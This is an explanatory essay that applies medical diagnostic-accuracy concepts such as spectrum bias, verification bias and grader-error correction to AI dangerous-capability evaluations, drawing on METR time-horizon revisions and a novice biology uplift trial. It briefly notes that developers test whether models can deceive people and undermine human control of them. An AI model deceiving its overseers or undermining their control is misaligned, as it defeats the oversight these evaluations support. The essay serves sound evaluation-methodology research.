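# Spectrum and verification bias in AI capability evaluations for safety decisions

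## How medicine judges a diagnostic test, and how its terms apply to AI evaluations

Spectrum bias and verification bias can each make a study misjudge the accuracy of a diagnostic test. Spectrum bias arises when the patients in the study differ from the patients who will take the test in practice. Verification bias arises when a patient's test result affects whether or how anyone checks it against a better procedure. Medical researchers have catalogued these and related errors over several decades, and reviewers now use a standard checklist of them to appraise studies.

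AI developers face a similar problem when they test, before release, whether a new model could, for example, help a beginner make a biological weapon. A reassuring result can count in favour of release, but how much reassurance it gives depends on how often the evaluation would miss the ability in a model that has it. Researchers have applied parts of the medical list to AI, mostly the statistics of graders that make mistakes. Nobody appears to have published work applying the whole list to capability evaluations, and the case for applying several of its entries to AI still rests on analogy with medicine.

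### The diagnostic accuracy study

A diagnostic accuracy study measures how often a test agrees with a better method of establishing the same fact. *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues, 2025) places such studies after the technical evaluation of a test and before studies of whether patients benefit from it. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a guideline for reporting accuracy studies, gives the standard terms. The index test is the test under evaluation. The target condition is the disease or other state it should detect. The reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether the target condition is present. An error-free reference standard would be a gold standard.

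A reference standard may be a laboratory test, an autopsy, a period of follow-up or the agreed opinion of several observers (Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues, 2004, *Development and validation of methods for assessing the quality of diagnostic accuracy*). Researchers treat the reference standard as correct when they calculate the index test's accuracy, so they count any disagreement between the two as an error by the index test, even if the reference standard was wrong.

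Suppose that researchers give a new scan to 1,000 patients with a suspected disease and then take a biopsy from every one of them. The scan is the index test and the biopsy is the reference standard. The results (invented here, in round numbers) fit in a two-by-two table:

| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan positive | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Scan negative | 10 | 720 | 730 |
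| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Five measures come out of this table:

- Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whose scan is positive: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whose scan is negative: 720 of 900, or 80%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive scans that are right: 90 of 270, or 33%.
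- Negative predictive value is the share of negative scans that are right: 720 of 730, or almost 99%.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated among patients whose true state is known. A doctor reading a scan does not know the patient's true state and needs the predictive values, which depend heavily on prevalence. If a second clinic used the same scan on 1,000 patients, 500 of whom had the disease, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the scan would be negative for 50 patients with the disease and 400 without it. One in nine negative results would therefore be wrong, compared with one in 73 at the first clinic.

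Sensitivity and specificity are not fixed properties of a test either, which Bossuyt and colleagues describe as well established. Whiting and colleagues give one reason. When family doctors refer patients to a hospital, the referred group has more disease and more severe disease. Severe disease is easier to detect, so sensitivity rises along with prevalence.

The way researchers recruit patients determines which of the five measures they can report. In a cohort design, they enroll everyone suspected of having the disease over some period. In a case-control design, they recruit known patients and, separately, people without the disease. Because researchers set the ratio of sick to healthy people in a case-control design, the table does not show the disease's real prevalence, and they cannot calculate predictive values from it, as Pavlou, Kurtz and Song point out in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies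 in Radiology* (2021).

Many tests give a number, such as the concentration of a substance in the blood, and someone must choose a cutoff above which the result counts as positive. A lower cutoff detects more sick people but also gives more healthy people a false positive. Researchers who choose the cutoff after seeing the data tend to overestimate how well the test will work on new patients.

### What capability evaluations are for

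A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave, and finds current methods unreliable for both. A dangerous-capability evaluation looks for abilities that could enable severe harm. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the industry body Frontier Model Forum says its member companies commonly evaluate capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks and autonomous AI research. Some developers also test whether a model can deceive people and undermine their control of it.

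The Forum sorts these assessments into three types, which differ in cost and in the strength of the evidence:

- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one, often on standard question sets. If the new model scores consistently lower than a model already judged safe enough to release, developers infer that it is safe enough too.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for one ability that experts regard as a barrier to causing harm. If laboratory skill is what stops novices from making a pathogen, evaluators test whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures.
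- A threat simulation runs a large part of a harmful scenario with safe substitutes. It often takes the form of an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the model.

Companies act on the results under written policies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published frameworks that name abilities which would pose an intolerable risk without safeguards, and they assess their models for those abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the procedure in a version of Anthropic's policy. If testing showed that a model was sufficiently below the relevant capability threshold, the company would keep its existing level of protection, the ASL-2 Standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer received a report on the testing, decided whether the evidence was good enough and settled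 any questions about deployment. If they chose to proceed, they informed the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A model past the threshold needed stronger safeguards before the company could deploy it.

A false alarm leads to further tests or to safeguards the model did not need, while a miss can put a dangerous capability into public use. The Frontier Model Forum therefore says that developers may choose to send too many models for deeper assessment, because overlooking a harmful capability is worse than running another assessment. Developers who do this accept lower specificity to gain sensitivity.

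### The attempt level: is the grader right about this attempt?

The medical terms apply to AI evaluations at two levels. At the attempt level, the case is one attempt by a model at one task. The index test is the grader, meaning the program, AI model or person that marks the attempt as passed or failed. The target condition is true success, and the reference standard is a better check that establishes it, such as a careful reading by experts. Prevalence is the model's true success rate.

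The same numbers as in the scan table can be used here. Out of 1,000 attempts, 100 truly succeed. The grader passes 90 of these and 180 of the 900 failures. An evaluator who reports the uncorrected pass rate gives a score of 27% to a model whose true success rate is 10%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out this error for graders that are themselves language models. The expected pass rate is

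pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

The first term counts the real successes that the grader passes, and the second counts the failures it passes by mistake. When a model rarely succeeds, the grader has many failures to pass by mistake, and the raw score comes out too high. When the model nearly always succeeds, the grader has more successes to reject by mistake, and the score comes out too low. The error switches from too high to too low at a true success rate of (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 67% for the grader in the table.

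Rearranging the equation gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating the prevalence of disease with an imperfect test:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the table's figures, this is 0.07 / 0.70, which recovers the true 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classic prevalence estimator, so the link between prevalence and success rate already appears in the AI literature.

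*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) illustrates the correction on a different kind of task. An AI judge decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism, and the researchers estimated its sensitivity at 87.1% and its specificity at 96.8%. Among pairs that included a human reviewer, the raw rate of matches was only around 5 to 8%, so a false-positive rate of 3.2% accounts for a large part of the matches. The formula reduces a raw rate of 5% to about 2%. For pairs of AI reviewers, the raw rate was around 20%. At that rate this judge's false positives and missed matches almost exactly cancel, so the correction changed it by less than one percentage point.

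The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero for a poor grader. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any error in the grader's estimated accuracy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines the use of one measurement of a judge's accuracy for several models. If the judge is more accurate on one model's answers than on another's, the comparison between the models is biased. The paper also notes that people routinely report raw judge scores without correction.

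The method also assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong, which a medical reader would question. Under that assumption, Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of answers differs between the set on which people measured the judge and the set they want to score. Spectrum bias is the observation that errors usually depend on other things too, such as how severe a case of the disease is or, for a grader, how subtle the mistake in an answer is.

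It also matters which outcome counts as positive. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), the judge looked for faults in the work of AI agents that handle customer transactions, so the target condition was a fault and a missed case made the agents look better. The judge found roughly a fifth of the known fault patterns. It reported no faults in one batch, and the paper argues that this result could not put any limit on the true fault rate without independent human checks. Those checks would supply the judge's sensitivity. Without that figure, a report of no faults may mean that there were none or that the judge missed them.

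### The model level: is the evaluation right about this model?

At the model level, the case is a model with its tools. The index test is a whole evaluation with a threshold, and the result is positive if the score reaches it. The target condition is that the model can give a specified actor a specified ability. The actor must be part of the definition because a model that greatly helps a novice may not help a specialist at all. For example, one formulation in the Frontier Model Forum's report covers significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy weapons of mass destruction.

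In an AI evaluation, sensitivity is the share that would score above the threshold among models that have the ability. Prevalence is the share that have the ability among models developers submit for evaluation. A decision to release a model after a negative result relies on the negative predictive value, which is the probability that a model scoring below the threshold lacks the ability.

AI evaluations have a weak reference standard, because no laboratory can let novices build a real weapon to see whether the model helps. The Forum regards threat simulations as the most direct measure widely available. It suggests using their results to set thresholds for cheaper tests, by finding which scores on those tests correspond to real help in a realistic setting. In medical terms, this is checking an index test against a reference standard, although the Forum does not use those words. The simulations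 rely on harmless substitutes for the dangerous steps, and a small simulation can miss a real effect by chance. They are also expensive, so few models go through one. Nobody has anything like a thousand frontier models with known dangerous abilities from which to fill in a two-by-two table, as a medical study can with a thousand patients.

Errors in grading individual attempts can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. In an evaluation with a 50% threshold, a model with a true success rate of 60% scores only 48% if the grader passes 80% of successes and no failures. A model with a true success rate of 30% scores 51% if the grader passes every success and 30% of failures. Developers may offset some of this error by using the same grader to set the threshold.

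Even with perfect grading, the evaluation can be inaccurate at the model level, because experts may have picked the wrong bottleneck. The Forum gives the example of a model that fails at devising new biological threats but could still contribute to an attack in ways nobody tested.

### Accuracy of the test and ability of the model

"Overestimate" can refer to the test or to the model, and the two are easy to confuse. Medical papers on bias report whether a flawed study makes a test look more accurate than it is, while people deciding whether to release a model want to know whether the model looks more capable than it is. Overestimating an evaluation's sensitivity leads people to underestimate what models can do, because they trust negative results that they should doubt.

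Suppose 40 of 100 models have a dangerous ability, and an evaluation for it has a specificity of 90%, so 54 of the 60 harmless models test negative. A flawed study has estimated the evaluation's sensitivity at 95%. If that were correct, the evaluation would miss 2 of the 40 models with the ability, and 2 of its 56 negative results, or one in 28, would be wrong. If the true sensitivity is 60%, the evaluation misses 16 of the 40, and 16 of its 70 negative results are wrong, nearly one in four.

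Overestimating specificity has the opposite effect. It leads people to accept false positives and so overstate what models can do. In the two-by-two table, the grader's pass rate was 27% and the true success rate was 10%. An evaluator who believed the grader's sensitivity was 100% instead of 90% would correct the score to just under 9%, which is too low. One who had the sensitivity right but believed the specificity was 90% instead of 80% would correct it to 21%, more than double the true rate. Some biases inflate both sensitivity and specificity, and their net effect on the estimated success rate then depends on the size of each error and on how often the model succeeds.

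Other faults, such as poor elicitation, lower the score directly. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, training or computing power. When it is done poorly, a capable model scores low, so the evaluation has lower sensitivity than it would with good elicitation. Anyone who applies a sensitivity figure measured under good elicitation to the poorer version overstates that version's accuracy and underestimates the model's ability.

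### The list of biases

The medical list took its present form as researchers tried to build a checklist. Whiting and colleagues searched the literature, found 55 studies that had measured how a design flaw affected test accuracy, and put the candidate items to a panel of nine experts. The resulting tool, QUADAS, has 14 questions, each answered yes, no or unclear, and it deliberately gives no total score. The latest version, QUADAS-3, appeared in February 2026, according to the University of Bristol.

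Eight entries matter most for AI evaluations. The medical examples in the table come from Whiting and colleagues and from Pavlou and colleagues, some of them simplified. The AI examples are analogies. The Frontier Model Forum discusses several of these problems, including refusals, missing tools and early model versions, but not under these names.

| Bias | What goes wrong | In medicine | In an AI evaluation |
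|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | The cases in the study differ from the cases the conclusion is about | Researchers try a scan for ruptured breast implants only on women who already have symptoms | Evaluators set short hacking puzzles, while the decision concerns attacks on real networks |
| Partial verification | The index test's result affects which cases anyone checks against the reference standard | Doctors order an X-ray of the heart's arteries mainly for patients with an abnormal heart scan | Reviewers read the attempts that the grader passed and leave the failed ones unread |
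| Differential verification | Positives and negatives go to different reference standards | Pathologists examine the appendix after a positive test; after a negative one, doctors wait and watch | Experts rerun each passed attempt in full and only skim the failed ones |
| Incorporation | The index test, or its source material, is part of the reference standard | Neurologists diagnose multiple sclerosis partly from the MRI scan whose accuracy is in question | The AI model that grades the attempts also wrote the answer key used to check its grades |
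| Review | Whoever reads one result knows the other, or has more or less information than in practice | A radiologist knows the ultrasound result while reading the X-ray of the veins | An expert sees the grader's mark before judging the attempt |
| Test execution | The study runs the test differently from the way people run it in practice | The study's operators have more experience than those in an ordinary clinic | Evaluators withhold internet access or software tools that users will have |
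| Uninterpretable results | Analysts drop or recode unclear results in a way that distorts accuracy | Analysts leave out arteries that calcium deposits make unreadable | A model refuses the task and evaluators record an inability |
| Change between test and reference | The case changes before the reference standard is applied | An infection clears up between the two tests | Evaluators test an early version of a model and the developer releases a later one |

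Whiting and colleagues call the word "bias" something of a misnomer in "spectrum bias", and Pavlou and colleagues mention the alternative "spectrum effect". A study that enrolls only severe cases may measure sensitivity correctly for those cases, and the error comes when somebody applies the figure to mild ones. The other entries in the table mostly distort the estimate even for the cases in the study.

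Reviewers have found uninterpretable results hard to assess. In *Evaluation of QUADAS, a tool for the quality assessment of diagnostic accuracy* (Whiting, Weswood and colleagues, 2006), three people applied the QUADAS checklist to 30 studies, and the item on uninterpretable results was among those that caused the most disagreement. Papers often did not make clear whether every result had been interpretable or the researchers had left some out without saying so.

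How to treat an unclear result depends on its cause. Fierenz and colleagues give the example of a lung cancer scan that ends early. If the patient was short of breath, the interruption is some evidence of disease, but an interruption caused by claustrophobia is not. Similarly, a server crash during an AI evaluation is probably unrelated to the model's ability, but a refusal may well be related to it, because models tend to refuse the tasks that look most dangerous. Pavlou and colleagues describe the effects of the usual treatments in medicine. Leaving unclear results out raises both sensitivity and specificity. Counting them as negative, as an evaluator does when recording a refusal as a failure, lowers sensitivity and raises specificity.

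Published studies often have several of these faults together. *Diagnostic Accuracy of VE1 Immunohistochemistry for BRAF p.V600E in Colorectal Carcinoma*, an October 2026 review of a tissue stain that detects a mutation in bowel cancer, applied QUADAS-3 to 28 accuracy estimates. It rated 20 of them at high risk of bias because of how researchers chose participants, and 16 because of how they established the target condition. Recurring problems included samples enriched with mutated tumors, genetic confirmation of only some results, and the exclusion of equivocal stains. These faults can bias estimates in opposite directions. For instance, confirming mainly the positives makes specificity look too low, while leaving out equivocal stains makes it look too high.

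## Case mix: which tasks, models and users are tested

In 1978 David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein observed that a diagnostic test's sensitivity and specificity can differ between groups of patients, depending on factors such as the severity and location of the disease. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) credits them with the first report of spectrum bias.

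In a well-known example, Lachs and colleagues (1992), in *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests*, studied urine dipsticks in adults whom clinicians suspected of having a urinary tract infection. Before any test, the clinicians estimated from symptoms how likely each patient was to have an infection. Laboratory staff then ran the dipstick and a bacterial culture, the reference standard. The dipstick detected 92% of infections among patients with a high prior suspicion (above 50%) but only 56% among those with a low prior suspicion. A doctor who applied the 92% figure to low-suspicion patients would expect to miss about one infection in twelve but would miss more than four in ten.

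### Spectrum effect and spectrum bias

A spectrum effect is a real difference in a test's accuracy between groups. It leads to spectrum bias when someone applies an accuracy figure measured on one mix of cases to a different mix.

Elie and Coste's own data, on 1,781 women who had a cervical smear, show how large the difference can be. Every woman also had the reference standard, a close examination of the cervix followed by a biopsy if anything looked abnormal. Most had come for routine screening, and the others had come to a referral clinic after an earlier abnormal smear.

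| | Screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Share with disease | 5% | 62% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 93% |
| Specificity | 94% | 60% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 12.3 | 2.3 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.32 | 0.12 |

Pooling the two groups gives a sensitivity of about 88%, because 285 of the 355 women with disease were at the referral clinics. A screening programme that relied on that figure would expect to miss 12% of cases but would actually miss 30%. Part of the difference in sensitivity between the groups arose because the pathologists knew the clinical history. When they read the slides without it, sensitivity was 75% in screening and 89% in the referral clinics.

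The last two rows of the table show why some statisticians use "spectrum bias" more narrowly. The positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), is the factor by which a doctor should multiply the odds of disease after a positive result. The negative ratio, (1 − sensitivity) divided by specificity, is the factor for a negative result. Sensitivity and specificity can both differ between groups while these ratios stay about the same. Elie and Coste use the term only when the ratios change too, because only then would a doctor with the wrong figures draw the wrong conclusion. In their analysis of the routine readings, the woman's age affected sensitivity and specificity but not the ratios, while the setting affected all of them. The broader meaning, a conclusion about one mix drawn from another, suits AI evaluations better because nobody has the data to estimate likelihood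 ratios for them.

### How the mix of tasks sets the score

An evaluation's overall score is a weighted average of the model's success rates on each type of task:

score = (share of type 1 × success rate on type 1) + (share of type 2 × success rate on type 2) + …

A hypothetical model succeeds on 90% of short tasks with checkable answers and on 30% of long, messy ones. If 80% of the tasks are short, it scores 78%. If 30% are short, it scores 48%. With a 50% threshold, the choice of tasks alone determines whether the evaluation flags the model.

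In medical terms, changing the mix of tasks changes the prevalence of success among attempts, even if the grader is perfect. At the model level, it changes the index test itself, and therefore the evaluation's sensitivity and specificity.

A weighted average is the wrong summary for some dangers, whatever the weights. Suppose a job has ten steps, eight of them easy for the model (90% success) and two hard (30%), with no second tries and no human help. The average success rate is again 78%, but the chance of completing all ten steps is 0.9⁸ × 0.3², or about 4%. An average can also understate the danger when the model can make repeated attempts. A model that breaks into a network on 5% of tries would have a 92% chance of getting into at least one of 50 similar networks, if the tries are independent.

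A grader's accuracy also depends on its case mix, meaning the attempts it scores. Suppose a grader rejects 95% of blatant failures and 60% of subtle ones. If 80% of failures are blatant, its specificity (the share of all failures it rejects) is 88%. If a stronger model fails more subtly and only 20% of its failures are blatant, specificity drops to 67%. If this model truly succeeds half the time and the grader passes 90% of successes, the raw pass rate is 61.5%. Correcting that rate with the old specificity gives 63%, which is further from the true 50%. Whether failures become subtler as models improve is an empirical question, but an evaluator who measured a grader on an older model's answers has reason to measure it again on the newer model's.

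Cost and ease of marking push test sets towards short, clear-cut tasks. Long tasks are expensive, partly because someone has to find out how long people need for them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost a million dollars. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that scoring success or failure mechanically favours cut-and-dried tasks. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* makes a similar point about biology benchmarks built from charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may lack the ambiguity of everyday laboratory data. OpenAI's alternative, BioBasicsBench, has 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. If models do worse on messy work, as the evidence below suggests,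 a test set of tidy tasks makes them look more capable than they are in practice.

Filtering for difficulty has the opposite effect. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests whether AI agents can decide which experiment a laboratory should run next. Its makers took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, withheld the scientists' choices, and reworked any task that an AI solver passed trivially. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. That figure describes performance on decisions hard enough to pass the difficulty filter. If half of a laboratory's real decisions were easy ones that an agent got right 95% of the time, and it got 41% of the rest right, its overall success rate would be 68%. (This is only an illustration, since LabBench counts criteria met rather than correct decisions.) Taking 41% as a measure of everyday usefulness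 would underestimate the agent. But for a danger that depends on the hard decisions, the filtered set could be the better mix. One-sentence hints also showed that the agents had knowledge they had failed to use, so a user who could supply the hint would get better results than the score suggests.

### What happened when METR changed its tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided an unusually well-documented case in January 2026. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human. To estimate it, METR gives the model a suite of tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

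METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15. It also revised the definition or human completion time of another 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated results for 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The table gives some of these results in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
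|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 0314) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster. The doubling time of the horizon fell from 165 days (129–211) to 131 days (107–161) for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. Over the whole period from 2019, using the old estimates for the earliest models, it stayed at about 196 days.

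The overlap between each new interval and the old one is weak evidence that the changes are noise, as METR points out. The intervals measure how much an estimate would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but these two suites share most of their tasks. The new suite kept 155 of the original 170, though METR revised some of them. Two estimates from largely the same tasks should be closer together than the intervals allow.

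METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural consequence of updating the pool "without having a rigid selection criteria". But the comparison does not isolate the effect of case mix. Some of the tasks METR revised or removed had been confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored, so the new suite is also a better measure. The trend lines are based on somewhat different sets of models. METR also changed its test software at the same time, though it found that this explained a relatively small share of the difference.

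The time horizon already partly adjusts for the task mix, because the fitted curve accounts for each task's length. If tasks of equal length were equally hard, adding more long tasks would hardly change the estimates. They changed anyway, which suggests that length captures only part of what makes a task difficult for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found further evidence of this by refitting the data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Both versions of GPT-4 lie in the flat stretch, where a small change in measured ability corresponds to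 a large change in minutes, so the 35% and 57% falls in their horizons may exaggerate the change in their measured ability.

The times humans take to complete the tasks are also uncertain, but *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. By comparison, changing the task suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by 21%.

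### Checkable tasks and tasks that need judgement

In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so its bar is presumably lower than practical usefulness. Models also did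 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

These results matter for a threshold about automating AI research, since research includes both checkable tasks and judgement tasks. An evaluation with only checkable tasks would support a much stronger claim than one with only judgement tasks. The right weights depend on how much each kind of task limits research progress, which nobody has settled.

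There is also reason to expect the gap to persist. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three metrics, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Easy checking makes a task more likely to enter a benchmark and makes developers more likely to train models on similar tasks. A benchmark could therefore overstate general ability even if its makers did not mean to pick tasks that suit the models.

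Evidence from inside AI companies is similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents affect the company's own research. According to Newsroom America, the company's models do less well on real tasks that employees assign them than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Naam estimated that, at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. The direction of this gap is more credible than its size. Naam's ratios compare a projection from another index with company data, so they are much less secure than a measurement of the same models on both kinds of task. Naam himself also raises the objection that employees may give agents tasks that nobody could complete.

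Evaluators have started to include tasks that require judgement in pre-release tests. For its preliminary evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks, including a competition to speed up the training of a small language model and a dataset of conceptual arguments. These tasks cover a broader range than a suite of coding problems, but five are too few to be a statistically representative sample of AI research. METR stated that it had not designed the evaluation to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

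### The mix of models

Measuring how often an evaluation catches dangerous models requires testing it on models that have the dangerous capability. The choice of those models matters, as the choice of patients does in a study of a medical test. Suppose an evaluation flags 95% of models that are clearly capable and 50% of those just past the threshold. If 80% of the capable models in a validation study are clear cases, the measured sensitivity is 0.86. If only 20% of the capable models that developers later submit are clear cases, the sensitivity in use is 0.59.

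If 40 of 100 models again have the ability and specificity is 90%, about one in eleven negative results would be wrong at a sensitivity of 86%, and nearly one in four at 59%.

The mix probably shifts in this direction. Researchers who need models with a known ability will tend to pick ones that obviously have it. But developers test each new model as they finish it, and the first model with a dangerous ability is likely to only just have it, unless progress comes in large jumps. Medical researchers see an extreme version of this problem in studies that compare patients with advanced disease to healthy volunteers and leave out everyone in between.

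Specificity also falls when more of the models without the ability are close to having it. Suppose an evaluation wrongly flags 2% of weak models and 30% of nearly capable ones. Its specificity is 92% if four-fifths of the models without the ability are weak and the rest are nearly capable, but 76% if those proportions are reversed. If the validation study used mostly weak models, the evaluation will therefore produce more false alarms than expected when used on a group with more nearly capable ones.

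If harm rises gradually with ability, missing a borderline model matters less than missing a clearly capable one, because the borderline model is less dangerous. This is less reassuring if developers set the threshold where they consider the risk unacceptable without safeguards, or if users can improve the model after release.

Practical limits also affect which models people can study. METR left more than half of its earlier models out of the January comparison because they were no longer accessible, would have needed a different scaffold, or had been far from the frontier when they came out. Those are sensible reasons in a study of trends in the best models, but a validation study would need the excluded models too, particularly those just below a threshold.

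### The mix of users

An uplift study measures what people can do with a model, so its case mix includes the participants. In 2025 the organisation Active Site ran an eight-week randomized trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the other had only the internet. Each person worked alone on hands-on tasks modelled on recovering an infectious virus from genetic material. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

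All the participants were novices, so the trial offers evidence about novices using the models of mid-2025 and very little about biology graduates or experienced virologists. Even the gap between novices and people with some training could matter, because one description of the danger in the Frontier Model Forum's report concerns people with "basic technical backgrounds", a group that could include many people more skilled than those in the trial.

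*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews participants' conversations and notebooks to find out where they failed. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments and a method on paper before assembling the fragments by hand. The trial had coded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but only 12 (21%) finished the task, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method, and 12 successes among 29 is 41%. Bad advice from the models therefore seems to explain some of the failures that observers had attributed to a lack of manual skill, though 17 people with the right fragments and method still failed.

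The reanalysis also found that mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much worse than 2026 models, and made several serious mistakes that the later models no longer make. A novice is more likely to ask a poor question and less likely to notice a wrong answer, so an older model might have helped a trained person where it failed a beginner. Newer models may have reduced that disadvantage, so the effect of the user mix may depend on which models are tested. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that future studies could find greater uplift, but only a new trial can confirm this.

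More skilled users do not always gain more from a model. A graduate can put advice to better use than a novice, but a specialist may hardly need it. Suppose a model raises the success rate of novices from 5% to 6%, of graduates from 20% to 35% and of specialists from 80% to 82%. The uplift would be one percentage point in a trial of novices, eight points in a trial with equal numbers of novices and graduates, and two points in a trial of specialists. A small trial would almost certainly not detect the one-point uplift. Each result would be correct for its participants, and a policy that protects against only one of these groups needs to specify which.

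Participants can differ from attackers in more than training. People who volunteer for a study may give up sooner than someone with a strong motive, and an attacker might have more than eight weeks, more money or a partner with laboratory experience. These differences would make a trial understate what a determined group could do. Other differences would make it overstate this, since an attacker may have to obtain materials that a study provides and work without a properly equipped laboratory.

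### Remedies and their limits

Evaluators can begin by stating which tasks, models and users their conclusion is about. METR said its own revision had highlighted the importance of defining the distribution of tasks it wants to measure. In *GDPx*, a commercial benchmark, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) name eleven domains, including chip design, cybersecurity and biology, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. They reject a mix based on shares of GDP or on the official list of occupations because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors. Stating these choices lets readers dispute them. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the relevant population would be the tasks involved in causing a particular harm, and economic value would be a poor guide to which tasks those are.

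Once the population is defined, evaluators could draw tasks from it at random. The medical counterpart is to enroll every patient suspected of having the disease, in order of arrival. A company could sample the jobs its employees give to AI agents, since it has a record of them. LabBench started from a comparable record of real laboratory decisions but then reworked the easy tasks. Sampling is much harder for dangerous capabilities, because there is no list of the tasks that future attacks will involve. Experts can draw up scenarios and sample from those, but the sample then represents the experts' ideas about attacks and cannot include a route they overlooked.

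It is easier for evaluators to report results separately for each stratum (a type of task or group of users). Medical guidelines recommend that studies report how accuracy varies between subgroups, and Elie and Coste support this. A reader who knows that a model scores 90% on short tasks and 30% on long ones can calculate its score for any mix of the two, or see that one hard step would block a whole plan.

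Splitting results into subgroups makes each estimate less precise. If the tasks were independent, a 50% success rate would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way on METR's 228 tasks, and about 18 points on the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Dividing the long tasks further, by subject or by how much judgement they need, would leave very few tasks in each group. The categories also overlap. In the smear study, smoking and education seemed to affect accuracy until Elie and Coste accounted for infection with human papillomavirus, age and setting. Similarly, long tasks may be hard because they are long or because they tend to be vague and poorly documented, and an analyst with a few dozen tasks can rarely tell which.

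Evaluators who have results for each stratum can reweight the score to match the target population. They multiply the success rate for each task type by that type's share of the real tasks, instead of its share of the test, and add the results. For the invented model, the score of 78% on a test with 80% short tasks becomes 48% for a population with 30% short tasks. If the test had 100 tasks, 80 short and 20 long, the margin of error would grow from about 7 percentage points to about 14, because the 20 long tasks would then have 70% of the weight.

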